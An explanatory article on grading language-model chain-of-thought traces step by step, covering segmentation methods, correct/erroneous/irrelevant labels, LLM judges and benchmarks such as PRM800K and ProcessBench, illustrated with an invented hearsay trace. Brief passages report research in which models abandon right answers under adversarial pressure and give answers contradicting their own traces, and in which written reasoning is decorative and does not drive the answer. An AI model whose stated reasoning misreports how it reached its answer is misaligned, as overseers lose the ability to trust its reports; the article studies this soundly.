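# Grading chain-of-thought reasoning step by step: correct, erroneous and irrelevant text, and language models as judges

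## What there is to grade in a model's written reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A model can answer a question straight away, or it can first write out some reasoning, called a "chain of thought". Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide the text into three parts: the query (the question and any documents that come with it), the trace (the written reasoning) and the final answer. In an example from *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022), Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The trace adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get the final answer, 39. Because the 74 is already in the text when the model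 does the subtraction, the model doesn't have to do the whole calculation at once.

The first models to write out their reasoning needed a prompt with worked examples. A reasoning model doesn't need one because it is trained to write a trace before it answers. These traces can run to thousands of tokens, so people usually grade them by cutting them into steps, which are contiguous pieces that each receive one label.

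A grader can check an answer by comparing it with a reference. Grading the reasoning takes longer and requires some knowledge of the subject, because the grader has to decide whether each step is true, follows from what came before and bears on the question. But the answer alone is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that if only the answer counts, a trace that is correct up to its last step scores zero, while a wrong or incomplete trace that happens to end on the right answer gets full marks.

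### A hearsay question, with an invented trace

Hearsay is roughly second-hand evidence, and US federal courts exclude it unless an exception applies. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(c), which the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* reproduces, a statement is hearsay only if the speaker did not make it while testifying at the current trial or hearing and a party offers it "to prove the truth of the matter asserted" in the statement.

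Suppose a party to a lawsuit must prove that Dan survived a car crash. A witness testifies that Dan said afterwards, "The brakes failed." Is this hearsay?

It is not, because although Dan spoke out of court, the party does not need his words to be true. Even if he was mistaken or lying about the brakes, the fact that he spoke shows he was alive. According to the official committee note to the rule, in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), nobody is relying on a statement's truth when it matters only because someone made it. If the party had wanted to prove that the brakes failed, the same words from the same witness would have met both conditions.

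Exercises of this kind are common in legal casebooks, and *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks for language models, includes a group of them. If the dispute is whether Alex is a soccer fan, his remark "I like soccer" is hearsay, but his remark that Real Madrid is the greatest team in the world is not. In another item from the collection, quoted in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a man accused someone of robbing a bank, and a party offers the accusation only to show that the accuser knew English. Models do make errors on this task. After a round of them, *Trace2Policy* (2026) had to narrow its instructions for models, adding a reminder that "not for truth" excludes any inference that works only if the content is true.

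No model wrote the following trace for Dan's case. It is an invention, with one irrelevant step and one error.

- S1. Hearsay is a statement that the speaker did not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true.
- S2. Dan spoke out of court.
- S3. Drivers should have their brakes checked every year.
- S4. The party is offering the statement to prove that the brakes failed.
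- S5. That is wrong: the party is offering it to show that Dan was alive.
- S6. So the statement is not hearsay.

S1, S2, S5 and S6 are correct steps because they are relevant to the question, true and properly inferred. S3 is sensible advice, but it is an irrelevant step because it doesn't help answer the question. S4 is an erroneous step because it misstates the purpose of the evidence, and S5 corrects that error.

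### Right answers from flawed reasoning, and the reverse

Reasoning can be sound or flawed and the answer right or wrong. Parts of the trace above are enough to build all four combinations.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | S1, S2, S5, then "not hearsay" | S1, S2, S5, then "hearsay" |
| Flawed reasoning | S1, S2, S4, then "not hearsay" | S1, S2, S4, then "hearsay" |

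A model that writes S1, S2 and S4 and answers "hearsay" has drawn a valid conclusion from a false premise. If it answers "not hearsay", it has made a further mistake that happens to cancel the effect of the false premise, and anyone who checks only the answer will give it full marks.

Models often reach right answers through flawed reasoning, though how often depends a lot on the grader. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) gave five models 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure. GPT-4o, the best of the five and now an old model, chose the right option 73.7% of the time, but only 44.5% of its traces had both the right option and error-free steps. By that count, about two in five of its right answers had flawed reasoning.

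However, the grader was again GPT-4o, and it graded harshly. One question concerns Marla, who is taking a two-year course in Denver and has no definite plans to leave. A trace described her intent as "somewhat ambiguous" and then correctly concluded that her domicile is Colorado. GPT-4o marked the description as a misinterpretation, although Mishra and colleagues call her plans ambiguous when they explain the same answer. People also graded 30 of GPT-4-turbo's traces by hand. They found that 60% had the right answer and 50% were flawless, a gap of 10 points. When the automatic grader went through all 175, the gap was 31 points (72.5% to 41.7%). The gap was also smaller under hand grading for the three other models that people graded. Thirty questions is a small sample, but some of the traces marked as flawed were probably just graded too harshly.

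The pattern appears in mathematics as well as law. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure of 51.8% for invalid traces with correct answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

Mishra and colleagues doubt that sound reasoning can end in a wrong answer. They argue that if a trace has only true premises and still ends in the wrong place, a premise must be missing. This overlooks cases where a model reasons to one conclusion and gives another as its answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) produced such cases by putting models under adversarial pressure to give up right answers. When Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer, on questions from two test sets, its trace still favoured the right option about half the time (50.7% and 50.0%). With its thinking mode off, the share was 13 to 15%. The samples were small, and the uncertainty range for the 50.0% figure is 35% to 65%.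 The judge in the experiment recorded only which option the trace reached, so the figures are evidence that an answer can contradict its trace, but they don't show whether every step was sound.

### Four properties of a step

People who call a step "good" may have any of four properties in mind. Each can hold without the next, and the last can hold without the first:

1. The step is correct, meaning true and properly inferred. S3 is correct in this sense and has no relevance to the question.
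2. The step is relevant. S2 is relevant, yet a model might well answer "not hearsay" with S2 deleted.
3. The step changes the answer. Suppose the user has let slip that the judge ruled "not hearsay", and this leads the model to write S5. S5 tips the answer, but it contains no mention of the judge.
4. The step reports what produced the answer. If a model answers "hearsay" because of S4, then S4 is an accurate record of how the model got there, and it is still false.

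The label "correct step" requires correctness and relevance together, which is why S3 does not earn it.

A reader needs only the query, the trace and some knowledge of the subject to judge whether a step is correct and relevant. Finding out whether a step changes the answer requires an experiment on the model. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, remove one sentence at a time and check whether the answer changes. Saffarini, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, plants errors in the steps instead, and reports that in roughly a fifth of trials across eleven models, the written reasoning did not drive the answer, even though it looked like a complete derivation. Establishing that a step describes what produced the answer is harder still, because the real cause may be missing from the trace.

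Wang and colleagues showed early on that the correctness and relevance of reasoning can have quite different effects on accuracy. They gave a 2022 model worked examples and then asked it 800 primary-school arithmetic problems. It got 15.4% right when the examples contained no reasoning, 48.5% when they contained sound reasoning, and 39.5% when the reasoning was deliberately made invalid. When the reasoning kept its form but was irrelevant to the question, accuracy fell to 11.0%, below the score with no reasoning. One therefore cannot infer the effect of a piece of reasoning from its logical quality. The result does not mean that a model can reach good answers through bad steps of its own, because the altered steps were in the prompt and the model's own traces were nearly always sound when its answers were right.

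Papers define these terms differently. Wang and colleagues call a piece of reasoning relevant if it concerns the same things as the query and alludes to what the query asks. Mishra and colleagues call a premise irrelevant if it does not help to solve the question, even if it is true. "Faithfulness" is even more ambiguous. Lee and Hockenmaier find that most authors use it to mean consistency with the query and the earlier steps, while others use it to mean an accurate representation of the model's internal reasoning. Only the second sense corresponds to the last property on the list.

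### Why reasons count in law

A court's written decision settles the dispute and explains why. In common-law systems such as that of the United States, it also becomes law for later cases, though Guha and colleagues stress that only the facts and reasoning the court needed to reach its decision are binding. If a judge admitted the testimony about Dan on the ground that remarks about brakes are never hearsay, the ruling would be right, but the next court to follow its reasoning would go wrong.

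Lawyers also expect more of an explanation than an absence of errors. Guha and colleagues grade explanations separately for correctness and for analysis, meaning the inferences that connect the facts to the rule. In one of their examples, Alice sells Bob a bike, and the question is whether the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, applies. An explanation that it applies because the Code governs all goods contains no errors but gets no credit for analysis, because it leaves out the step that a bike is a good.

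*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) warns that errors in a trace can be critical in law and medicine, even when the answer is correct, if people rely on the model's response for important decisions. Courts have begun to police the citations in legal arguments directly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions that one state changed its court rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

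### A short history of step grading

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues put worked examples with written reasoning into the prompt and large models became much better at some multi-step problems. Automatic metrics for the reasoning soon followed, including ROSCOE, which scores qualities such as correctness, informativeness, consistency and coherence. OpenAI used human labellers for PRM800K, the step labels behind *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They marked a step neutral if it was appropriate, correct and easy to check, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise; in the second phase they stopped at the first negative step. Researchers use labels like these to train process reward models, which score each step of a new trace. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a similar scheme for subjects beyond mathematics, with an "OK" grade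 that includes correct but unnecessary steps. Much recent work has machines label the steps and people check a sample. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) derives its labels from completions that a model writes from different points in a trace, and people who checked 450 of the labels changed 46. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a language model to label the steps, and in a check of 50 traces its labels agreed with the research team's 84% of the time. Other work prompts a language model to act as the grader, known as an LLM judge. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) combines the verdicts of several judges and keeps the most specific description of a fault where they overlap.

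## Dividing a trace into pieces that can be labelled

A trace has to be divided into steps before the steps can be labelled. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on ending a model's reasoning early to save money, lists the main methods as cutting at every token or sentence, cutting at paragraph breaks, having the model write separators as it reasons, and asking a model to split the text into steps. It finds no consensus on what a step is. The choice matters because a label applies to the whole piece, and a large piece can contain both an error and sound reasoning. A very small piece may contain nothing that could be true or false.

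### Two meanings of "token by token"

Tokens are the smallest unit, and a trace is already divided into them because the model generates it one token at a time. But grading "token by token" can mean two different things.

They may mean that a judge labels spans (continuous stretches of text, such as sentences or steps) and each token inherits its span's label. If the judge marks S4 in the hearsay trace as erroneous, every token in "The party is offering the statement to prove that the brakes failed" counts as erroneous. The token count then measures how much of the trace the error takes up, not whether each word is wrong.

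They may also mean that a judge assesses each token separately. This rarely makes sense, because a single token seldom asserts anything. The token "brakes", for example, is neither true nor false. A wrong number is the closest to an exception, but the 9 in "5 + 3 = 9" is wrong only because of the tokens before it.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JuDi*, tried to get a model to pick out the individual tokens that introduce an error. They wanted to speed up a system in which a small model drafts text and a larger model checks it. The system runs faster if the larger model accepts harmless differences, so it helps to know which tokens cause errors. For a test in the appendix, they took 2,000 school arithmetic problems that the large model had solved and the small one had not. They gave a third model, Qwen3-Max, each question with its correct and wrong solutions, and told it to mark only the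 tokens that introduced the error. This cost about $10 in total.

In the printed examples, Qwen3-Max mostly marked whole expressions. In one problem, James writes a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. The small model left out the "twice", and Qwen3-Max marked "2 * 3 = 6 pages per week". It did not mark the next line, although the yearly total there is wrong for the same reason. In another example, about two runners, it marked a wrong total and then marked the same total again further down. Qwen3-Max therefore treated inherited errors differently in the two examples, even though the prompt was the same.

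Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-Max's marks and compared it with one trained on labels from AutoJudge, an earlier method that replaces a token and checks whether the final answer changes. The classifier trained on Qwen3-Max's marks did consistently worse when almost no loss of accuracy was allowed. They attribute this to Qwen3-Max marking tokens that look suspicious, which are not always the ones that change the outcome. This is a reason not to use a model's marks to find decisive tokens. It is weaker evidence about whether the marks pick out real errors, because the test did not compare them with a person's marks.

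AutoJudge labels tokens by their effect, which is sensible for single tokens, but the labelling takes a lot of computation and the results are unstable. Labelling one set of arithmetic problems with a 70-billion-parameter model took more than 2,700 GPU hours, and only 25.4% of tokens were consistently critical across four trials.

Spans can also be too long. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier scheme in which human annotators labelled every token after the first error as bad. In their example, an answer names two wrong countries, Portugal and Poland, and the bad label covers everything from "Portugal" onwards.

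### Sentences, blank lines and transition words

A short program can split a trace into sentences with almost no computation, and it will make the same cuts every time. But sentences and steps often don't match. *TRACES* points out that one step of mathematical reasoning may take several sentences. In legal text, a crude splitter will also mistake the three periods in "Fed. R. Evid. 801(c)" for sentence endings.

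Most researchers cut at blank lines instead. Reasoning models already separate parts of their reasoning with blank lines, so this takes just as little work. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends the practice by pointing to PRM800K, whose steps were on separate lines and often matched the natural stages of a solution, but it notes that there has been little direct testing of how best to cut a trace.

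Splitting a trace at blank lines sometimes isolates the irrelevant text a grader wants to find. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution to a problem about remainders in which the model brings up the law of cosines, "not needed for this case, but for completeness". The blank lines around this remark make it a separate step, which a judge could easily label irrelevant.

According to *Reasoning Jury*, cutting at blank lines may also split a piece of code, a derivation or a list of cases, and it leaves too few places to cut when a model uses single line breaks. The paper therefore cuts at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. An equation without closing punctuation then stays attached to the text that follows. Lee and Hockenmaier add that a model's layout depends heavily on the examples in its training data.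 A count of 40 steps for one model and 20 for another may therefore reflect only a difference in formatting.

Long traces also produce many steps. Xiong and colleagues cut traces at blank lines and found that most open reasoning models exceed 150 steps, with only about 30 tokens in each. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) merges neighbouring steps to cap the number at 100 and save computation. A trace with 250 steps becomes 100 pieces, each combining two or three of the original steps regardless of content.

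Another method that takes little compute is to split the trace at words that signal a change of direction, such as "Now". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does this with a list of markers for each model, and merges short pieces using a threshold of 100 characters. On 545 traces from one model, this produced an average of 62.1 pieces per trace. Of these pieces, 91.5% matched the cuts that GPT-5 Mini made, 8.4% were too large, and almost none were too small. The agreement is good, but it is with another automated method, and each new model needs a new list of markers.

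### Self-contained claims

A sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one. Suppose the hearsay trace had said, "Dan spoke out of court, and the party is offering his words to prove that the brakes failed." The first claim is true and the second is false, so no single label fits the sentence. A grader can avoid this by splitting the sentence into claims that each make sense alone. Lee and Hockenmaier mention semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom, as one automatic way to get smaller pieces.

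Claims are easier to check than sentences, but extracting them usually means rewriting the text. For example, S5 includes "the party is offering it to show that Dan was alive", which is self-contained only after replacing "it" with "Dan's statement". The new wording isn't in the trace, so it has no tokens there to count. A list of claims can also lose the reasoning that connects them. Without the "So" in S6, a judge can still check whether the statement is not hearsay, but can't see that the trace presents it as a conclusion from the earlier steps.

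### Coherent chunks found by a model

A language model can divide a trace according to meaning. *AbductionBench* (2026) instructs the model to follow any step numbers or similar markers already in the trace, and otherwise to start a new step whenever the reasoning starts doing something different. *SafeRBench* (2025) asks for pieces that each have one purpose and may run to several sentences. It also tells the model to merge consecutive small pieces that would get the same label. Merging keeps the list short, but it makes the cuts depend on the labels, so a labelling mistake can lead to a wrong cut.

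*Reasoning Jury* gives two reasons for not using a general-purpose model to divide a trace: the cuts vary between runs, and the model may alter the text as it copies it.

Xiong and colleagues address the copying problem by checking every copy, then train models to divide their own reasoning as they write it. Under their rules, a chunk should have a single purpose, such as setting up an equation or completing one calculation, and its lines should form an unbroken train of thought. A new chunk starts when the reasoning enters a new phase, for example when it moves from solving for a variable to checking the answer, or when it breaks off for an explanatory aside.

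To produce training examples, they had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, write 16 solutions to each of 20,000 mathematics problems, and kept up to four correct ones per problem. Llama-3.1-70B then made eight attempts at dividing each solution into chunks. They discarded attempts that altered the original text or broke the required format, and trained the small model on the rest. They did much the same for a 7-billion-parameter version. The trained models put a tag at the beginning and end of each chunk.

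| Model | Steps cut at blank lines | Chunks after training | Accuracy on MATH500, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.6 | 6.0 | 44.2%, 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9 | 6.8 | 73.3%, 73.3% |

The solutions stayed about the same length, so the chunks are larger than the blank-line steps. In one printed example, the problem is to find f(5), where f(x) is x − 3 if x is at least 6, and f(f(x + 5)) otherwise. Blank lines split the solution into seven pieces and separate "f(10) = 7" from its immediate consequence, "f(5) = f(7)". The chunked version has three pieces and keeps these two lines together. Larger chunks also save money when each one needs a label. In the judge's training data, the number of pieces fell from about 5.5 million to 3.5 million.

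The solutions were short, and all of the training examples for chunking ended in a correct answer. Xiong and colleagues expect the method to help even more with reasoning models, but they lacked the resources to test this. A long trace with many false starts could be harder to divide. The method also requires access to the model for training, so someone without that access who wants to grade a finished trace has to prompt another model to divide it.

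### Nodes in a dependency graph

A dependency graph records which steps rely on which. Each step is a node, and an arrow runs from a premise to the conclusion the model draws from it. In the hearsay trace, arrows run from S1, S2 and S5 to S6. No arrow starts or ends at S3, which strongly suggests that S3 is irrelevant.

Lee and Hockenmaier describe a variant in which the nodes are facts or quantities and the arrows are steps. In the problem about Leah's chocolates, "subtract 35" would be the arrow from 74 to 39. A program can then compare the trace with a graph of the correct solution. This works well for simple arithmetic, but they warn that it may not work for complex mathematics or everyday reasoning, which have no obvious graph.

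Graphs take the most work because someone has to cut the trace first and then identify the connections. A trace with 150 steps has 11,175 pairs that could be connected. Models also often leave the connections unstated. For example, it is unclear which of the earlier steps the "So" in S6 refers to.

### The hearsay trace, cut in two ways

Suppose the six steps of the hearsay trace have the token counts below, which are not the actual counts for the printed sentences. One grader keeps all six steps, and another merges S4 and S5.

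| Text | Tokens with six steps | Tokens with five steps |
|---|---|---|
| S1: definition of hearsay | 20 | 20 |
| S2: Dan spoke out of court | 18 | 18 |
| S3: drivers should check their brakes | 30 | 30 |
| S4: the party wants to prove that the brakes failed | 22 | 48, merged with S5 |
| S5: that is wrong, the party wants to show that Dan was alive | 26 | (in the row above) |
| S6: so the statement is not hearsay | 14 | 14 |
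| Total | 130 | 130 |

Both cuts are defensible. S4 and S5 both address why the party is offering the statement, so a grader who wants one purpose per piece could keep them together. A program that merges short pieces might also join them, since S4 as printed is only 68 characters long. But S5 checks and rejects S4, and under Xiong and colleagues' rules a move to checking starts a new chunk.

The six-step version is easier to label because the error and its correction are in separate steps. If the judge calls the merged step erroneous, 26 tokens of correct reasoning get the wrong label, and if it calls the step correct because it ends in the right place, the 22-token error is not counted. The number of erroneous tokens in the same text can therefore be 22, 48 or 0.

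### Matching labels to the text

Once a judge has found an error, it has to indicate where the error is. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) distinguishes three ways of doing this. The judge can copy out the whole text with tags around the relevant spans, give the positions where each span starts and ends, or quote each span and leave a program to find it in the text.

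Quoting takes little compute, but the program may not find the quotation in the trace. Models tend to tidy up text as they copy it, and they sometimes correct factual mistakes, including those the judge is supposed to quote. For example, a judge quoting S4 might write that the party is offering the statement to prove that Dan was alive, which matches nothing in the trace. Short quotations can also match more than one passage. The phrase "party is offering" appears in both S4 and S5, and only one of them is wrong.

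Marking text by position saves the judge from copying it, but models are bad at the counting this requires. Semin and colleagues tested the methods on several tasks, including finding grammatical errors. Their score combined precision and recall, so it fell when a model marked the wrong text or missed text it should have marked. A 24-billion-parameter model scored 31.3 out of 100 with tags, 15.5 with quotations and 7.2 with positions. Part of the gap between tags and quotations probably comes from unusual spacing in the test texts, which models tend to correct when they quote. When they restricted the model to quoting only text that was really there, its quotation score rose to 23.0. Tags were the most reliable method overall, but they require the judge to write out the entire trace again.

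A set of labels can also leave gaps or overlap. If the judge skips S3, 30 of the 130 tokens have no label, and if it marks S4 once alone and once together with S5, S4's 22 tokens have two labels. The segmentation prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires every character to belong to exactly one piece and the pieces, joined in order, to reproduce the trace exactly. A program can check this quickly, but it cannot check whether the cuts are in sensible places.

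Different boundaries also make it hard to compare two graders. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) explain that Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, works only if both graders label the same fixed pieces. They instead measure how much the graders' spans overlap, with partial credit. If one grader marks S4 as an error and another marks S4 and S5 together, the 22 tokens they share are all of the first grader's span and 46% of the second's. The harmonic mean of these two proportions, called F1, is 0.63. Both graders noticed the same mistake, and the score is below 1 only because their boundaries differ. Scores this low are normal when people choose their own spans. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), human annotators marking translation errors reached an overlap score of at most 0.51 with one another.

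*Reasoning Jury* avoids most of these problems by first dividing the trace into numbered steps, so a judge can cite step 14 instead of quoting it. Semin and colleagues' results give this some support, since adding position numbers to the text raised scores by 24 to 52 points in one task. Numbered steps also give every grader the same pieces to label, but a judge can't label an error and its correction separately if both are in the same step.

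## Labelling steps as correct, erroneous or irrelevant

Once a trace is split into steps, a grader labels each one correct, erroneous or irrelevant. A correct step is relevant to the question, is true and follows from what came before. An erroneous step is relevant to the question but contains a falsehood, a misreading of the material or an inference that does not follow. An irrelevant step does nothing towards answering the question, whether or not it is true.

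To give each step exactly one label, the grader asks four questions in order and stops at the first "no":

1. Does the step assert anything? If not, it is irrelevant. "Okay, let me think" is an example.
2. Does the assertion bear on the question? If not, the step is irrelevant.
3. Is it true to the material, meaning the query and any outside law or facts that the trace relies on? If not, the step is erroneous.
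4. Does it follow from what came before? If not, the step is erroneous. If it does, the step is correct.

A step that only states a rule or a fact needs no support from earlier steps, so it passes the last question automatically. In the hearsay trace, S1 and S2 pass it this way. S3 fails the second question. S4 passes the second question because whether a statement is hearsay depends on why a party offers it, but it fails the third. S5 and S6 pass all four.

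A true step can still fail the last question. If the trace had no S5, the conclusion in S6 would still be correct, but it would not follow from S1, S2 and S4, so S6 would be erroneous. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of models' mistakes on puzzles, has a separate category called "fortuitous correctness" for steps that reach a correct conclusion from a flawed premise by luck.

### Relevance and correctness are separate

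Relevance and correctness can vary independently, which gives four combinations, but there are only three labels:

| | True and properly inferred | False or badly inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Bears on the question | Correct | Erroneous |
| Does not bear on the question | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The bottom row loses information about whether a step is true. If S3 had been "Federal law requires every driver to have their brakes checked monthly," it would have been both false and unrelated to hearsay. Because the grader checks relevance first, the step would be labelled irrelevant and not counted as an error. A grader who checked truth first would label it erroneous, and so count a mistake that has no effect on the argument.

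The right order depends on the purpose of the grading. A lawyer who plans to reuse the text would want to know about a false statement of law wherever it appears, while someone who only wants to know whether the argument holds can ignore one in an irrelevant step. The safest approach is to record relevance and correctness separately and work out the single label afterwards. This takes more work, because the grader also has to check the facts in irrelevant steps. The annotators for *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about source documents, similarly recorded two judgements per step, marking whether it was true to the source and, separately, the category of error.

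### How other schemes divide the same steps

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria that researchers use into four groups:

- Groundedness: the step is true according to the query. If a document in the query gives Buddy Rich's birthplace as New York, a step that puts it in Chicago fails.
- Validity: the step contains no errors. Some researchers require earlier steps to entail it, and others only require that they don't contradict it. In mathematics, validity usually means that the calculation is right.
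- Coherence: the earlier steps supply whatever the step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if nothing explains where the 42 came from.
- Utility: the step contributes to reaching the right answer.

The same sentence can fail different criteria in different traces. Einstein died in 1955, so "Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded if the query gives the correct year. If earlier steps instead give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, the sentence is invalid. A step can also fail several criteria at once, so grading it on all four preserves information that a single label would lose.

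Groundedness corresponds roughly to the question about truth, and validity and coherence to the question about what came before. Utility is close to relevance but not the same. S4 is relevant because it addresses the purpose of the evidence, but it has low utility because it leads away from the right answer. If graders used utility in place of relevance, most erroneous steps would also be labelled irrelevant, and it would be hard to tell a mistake in the argument from a digression.

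PRM800K's neutral label does not cover the same steps as "irrelevant". A neutral step must be appropriate in context. S3 is out of place in an argument about hearsay, so it is negative, as an outright error would be. A correct step that is too hard to check is also negative. Elsewhere, *Let's Verify Step by Step* describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones and poor suggestions that are technically valid. A neutral step can therefore be harmless padding or slightly dubious.

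*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) required much less of its annotators. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics read each solution and either identified the earliest step with an error or declared every step correct. Errors could be mathematical (a wrong calculation), logical (an invalid deduction or unwarranted assumption), conceptual (a misunderstood problem or concept) or errors of completeness (a missing condition or justification). The experts did not have to record the type of error, because Zheng and colleagues considered sorting errors by type intractable. Padding counts as correct because irrelevance is not one of the error types.

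First-error labelling is quick, but it can leave much of a trace without labels. The second phase of PRM800K also used it. In an annotated example that OpenAI published with the data, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, which is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The trace has 16 steps. Step 3 gives the factors of 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴ (they are really 2⁶ × 5⁵), and the labels end there. The next ten steps correctly work out the factors of 20! without relying on the mistake, but they have no labels. Only the last two steps use the wrong factorisation, and they lead to an answer of 320,000, which cannot be a factor of 200,000 because it is larger.

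Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, went the other way and defined nine categories. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to introduce particular faults:

- redundant steps, which a reader could delete without affecting the solution
- circular reasoning
- statements that contradict known facts
- steps that contradict other steps
- rules that hold in another field or case but not in this one
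- false statements made with great confidence
- missing conditions or premises
- statements that look right but contain a subtle alteration.

The ninth category contains correct alternative solutions, which test whether a grader accepts more than one way to reach an answer. Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps do not affect correctness, but the benchmark still counts them as errors. A process reward model therefore does worse on the benchmark if it gives a harmless redundant step a high score.

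*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026), a different work from *TRACES*, labels what a sentence does in an argument. Six of its labels come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A claim is the conclusion of an argument, data are the facts behind it, and a warrant is the reasoning that connects the two. Backing supports the warrant, for example with a definition. A qualifier expresses certainty or doubt, and a rebuttal raises an exception or counterargument. Two more labels, monitoring (which includes noticing errors) and evaluation (judging the quality of the reasoning), are based on John Flavell's psychological work on how people monitor their own thinking. A sentence can have several labels, and fillers such as "Hmm" have none.

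These labels describe a step's role but don't show whether the step is true. S4 and S5 both provide data about why the party is offering the statement, but S4 is wrong and S5 is right. Kim and Yang acknowledge that their method gives high scores to well-constructed arguments from false premises. The roles can still help a grader apply the four questions, since data only need to be true, while a warrant must pass a test of inference.

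The table applies the published definitions to the hearsay trace. None of these research teams labelled it.

| Step | Label | PRM800K, second phase | ProcessBench | PRMBench | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: definition of hearsay | Correct | Positive | No error | No error | Backing |
| S2: Dan spoke out of court | Correct | Positive | No error | No error | Data |
| S3: drivers should check their brakes | Irrelevant | Negative, labelling stops | No error | Error (redundant) | Claim |
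| S4: the party wants to prove that the brakes failed | Erroneous | No label | First error | Error (false) | Data |
| S5: that is wrong, the party wants to show that Dan was alive | Correct | No label | No label | No error | Monitoring, data |
| S6: so the statement is not hearsay | Correct | No label | No label | No error | Claim |

A strict PRM800K labeller would stop at the harmless S3 and never reach the real mistake. A more lenient one might call S3 neutral and stop at S4. Two data sets can therefore mark different steps as the "first bad step" even when neither labeller has misread the trace.

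### Hard cases

S5 corrects the error in S4, but S4 is still erroneous and S5 is correct. First-error labelling leaves S5 unlabelled, so a trace that repairs its mistake looks the same as one that does not. Song and colleagues count a contradiction between steps as an error, but their definition does not settle which step is at fault. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, existing metrics also give low scores to wrong steps that a model later corrects, because those steps contradict later ones and have little to do with the final answer. PRM800K's labelling instructions allow the top rating for a step that points out a previously unnoticed mistake.

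S4 would be different if it were only a hypothesis: "Suppose the party is offering the statement to prove that the brakes failed. Then it would be hearsay. But the party only has to show that Dan survived." The first two sentences together make a true conditional claim, and the third explains why the condition does not hold, so the text is correct if it is graded as one step. If "Suppose..." is a separate step, it asserts nothing and counts as irrelevant, which unfairly penalizes a useful way of reasoning. A grader can avoid this by keeping a supposition and its consequence in the same step.

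*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), in which physicists annotated models' reasoning, defines the first error as the earliest step that "commits to a false claim". A model can therefore try out a false idea without making an error. Similarly, when annotators using the *CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines* look for the places where a model carries out a known step, they do not count considering an action or listing it as a possibility. Zheng and colleagues include unwarranted assumptions among logical errors, so annotators must decide whether the trace is assuming something or only exploring it. PRM800K's instructions allow the top rating for a reasonable attempt that later fails, but call for a negative rating for an immediately obvious dead end.

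Schemes disagree most about steps that follow logically from an earlier error. Suppose S4 led straight to "So the statement is hearsay." This follows from S4 but is false, so it is erroneous under the four questions. The drawback is that one mistake can produce a long run of erroneous steps. Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error for this reason. If a model calculates x = 2 when x is 3, they explain, its later algebra may follow all the rules and still use the wrong value. The annotators for *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) also skipped everything after the first mistake to avoid this ambiguity.

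Other schemes keep labelling steps after an error. In *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, several steps can be erroneous, but an early mistake does not automatically make unchanged later steps wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* uses "compounded failure" for a wrong conclusion from a wrong premise and "deductive failure" for bad reasoning from a correct one. This distinction is worth adopting because, if the grader notes which errors are inherited, a reader can count the model's separate mistakes and see how much of the trace they affected.

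Models also often check their work. After S6, a trace might continue, "Let me double-check. Dan spoke out of court, and the party only wants to show that he was alive. So it's not hearsay." This is true, but it only repeats S2, S5 and S6, so it is irrelevant. A check is correct if it tests the result in a new way, even if the answer stays the same. An example is checking whether the party would still prove its point if Dan had been lying.

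Under PRM800K, a restatement that adds nothing is neutral, and a repetitive pattern that should obviously stop is negative. Song and colleagues treat repetition as a redundancy error, while Zheng and colleagues do not count it as an error. In *PHANTOM RECALL* it would be a "declarative statement", the category for steps that restate a clue or an earlier finding without drawing a new conclusion.

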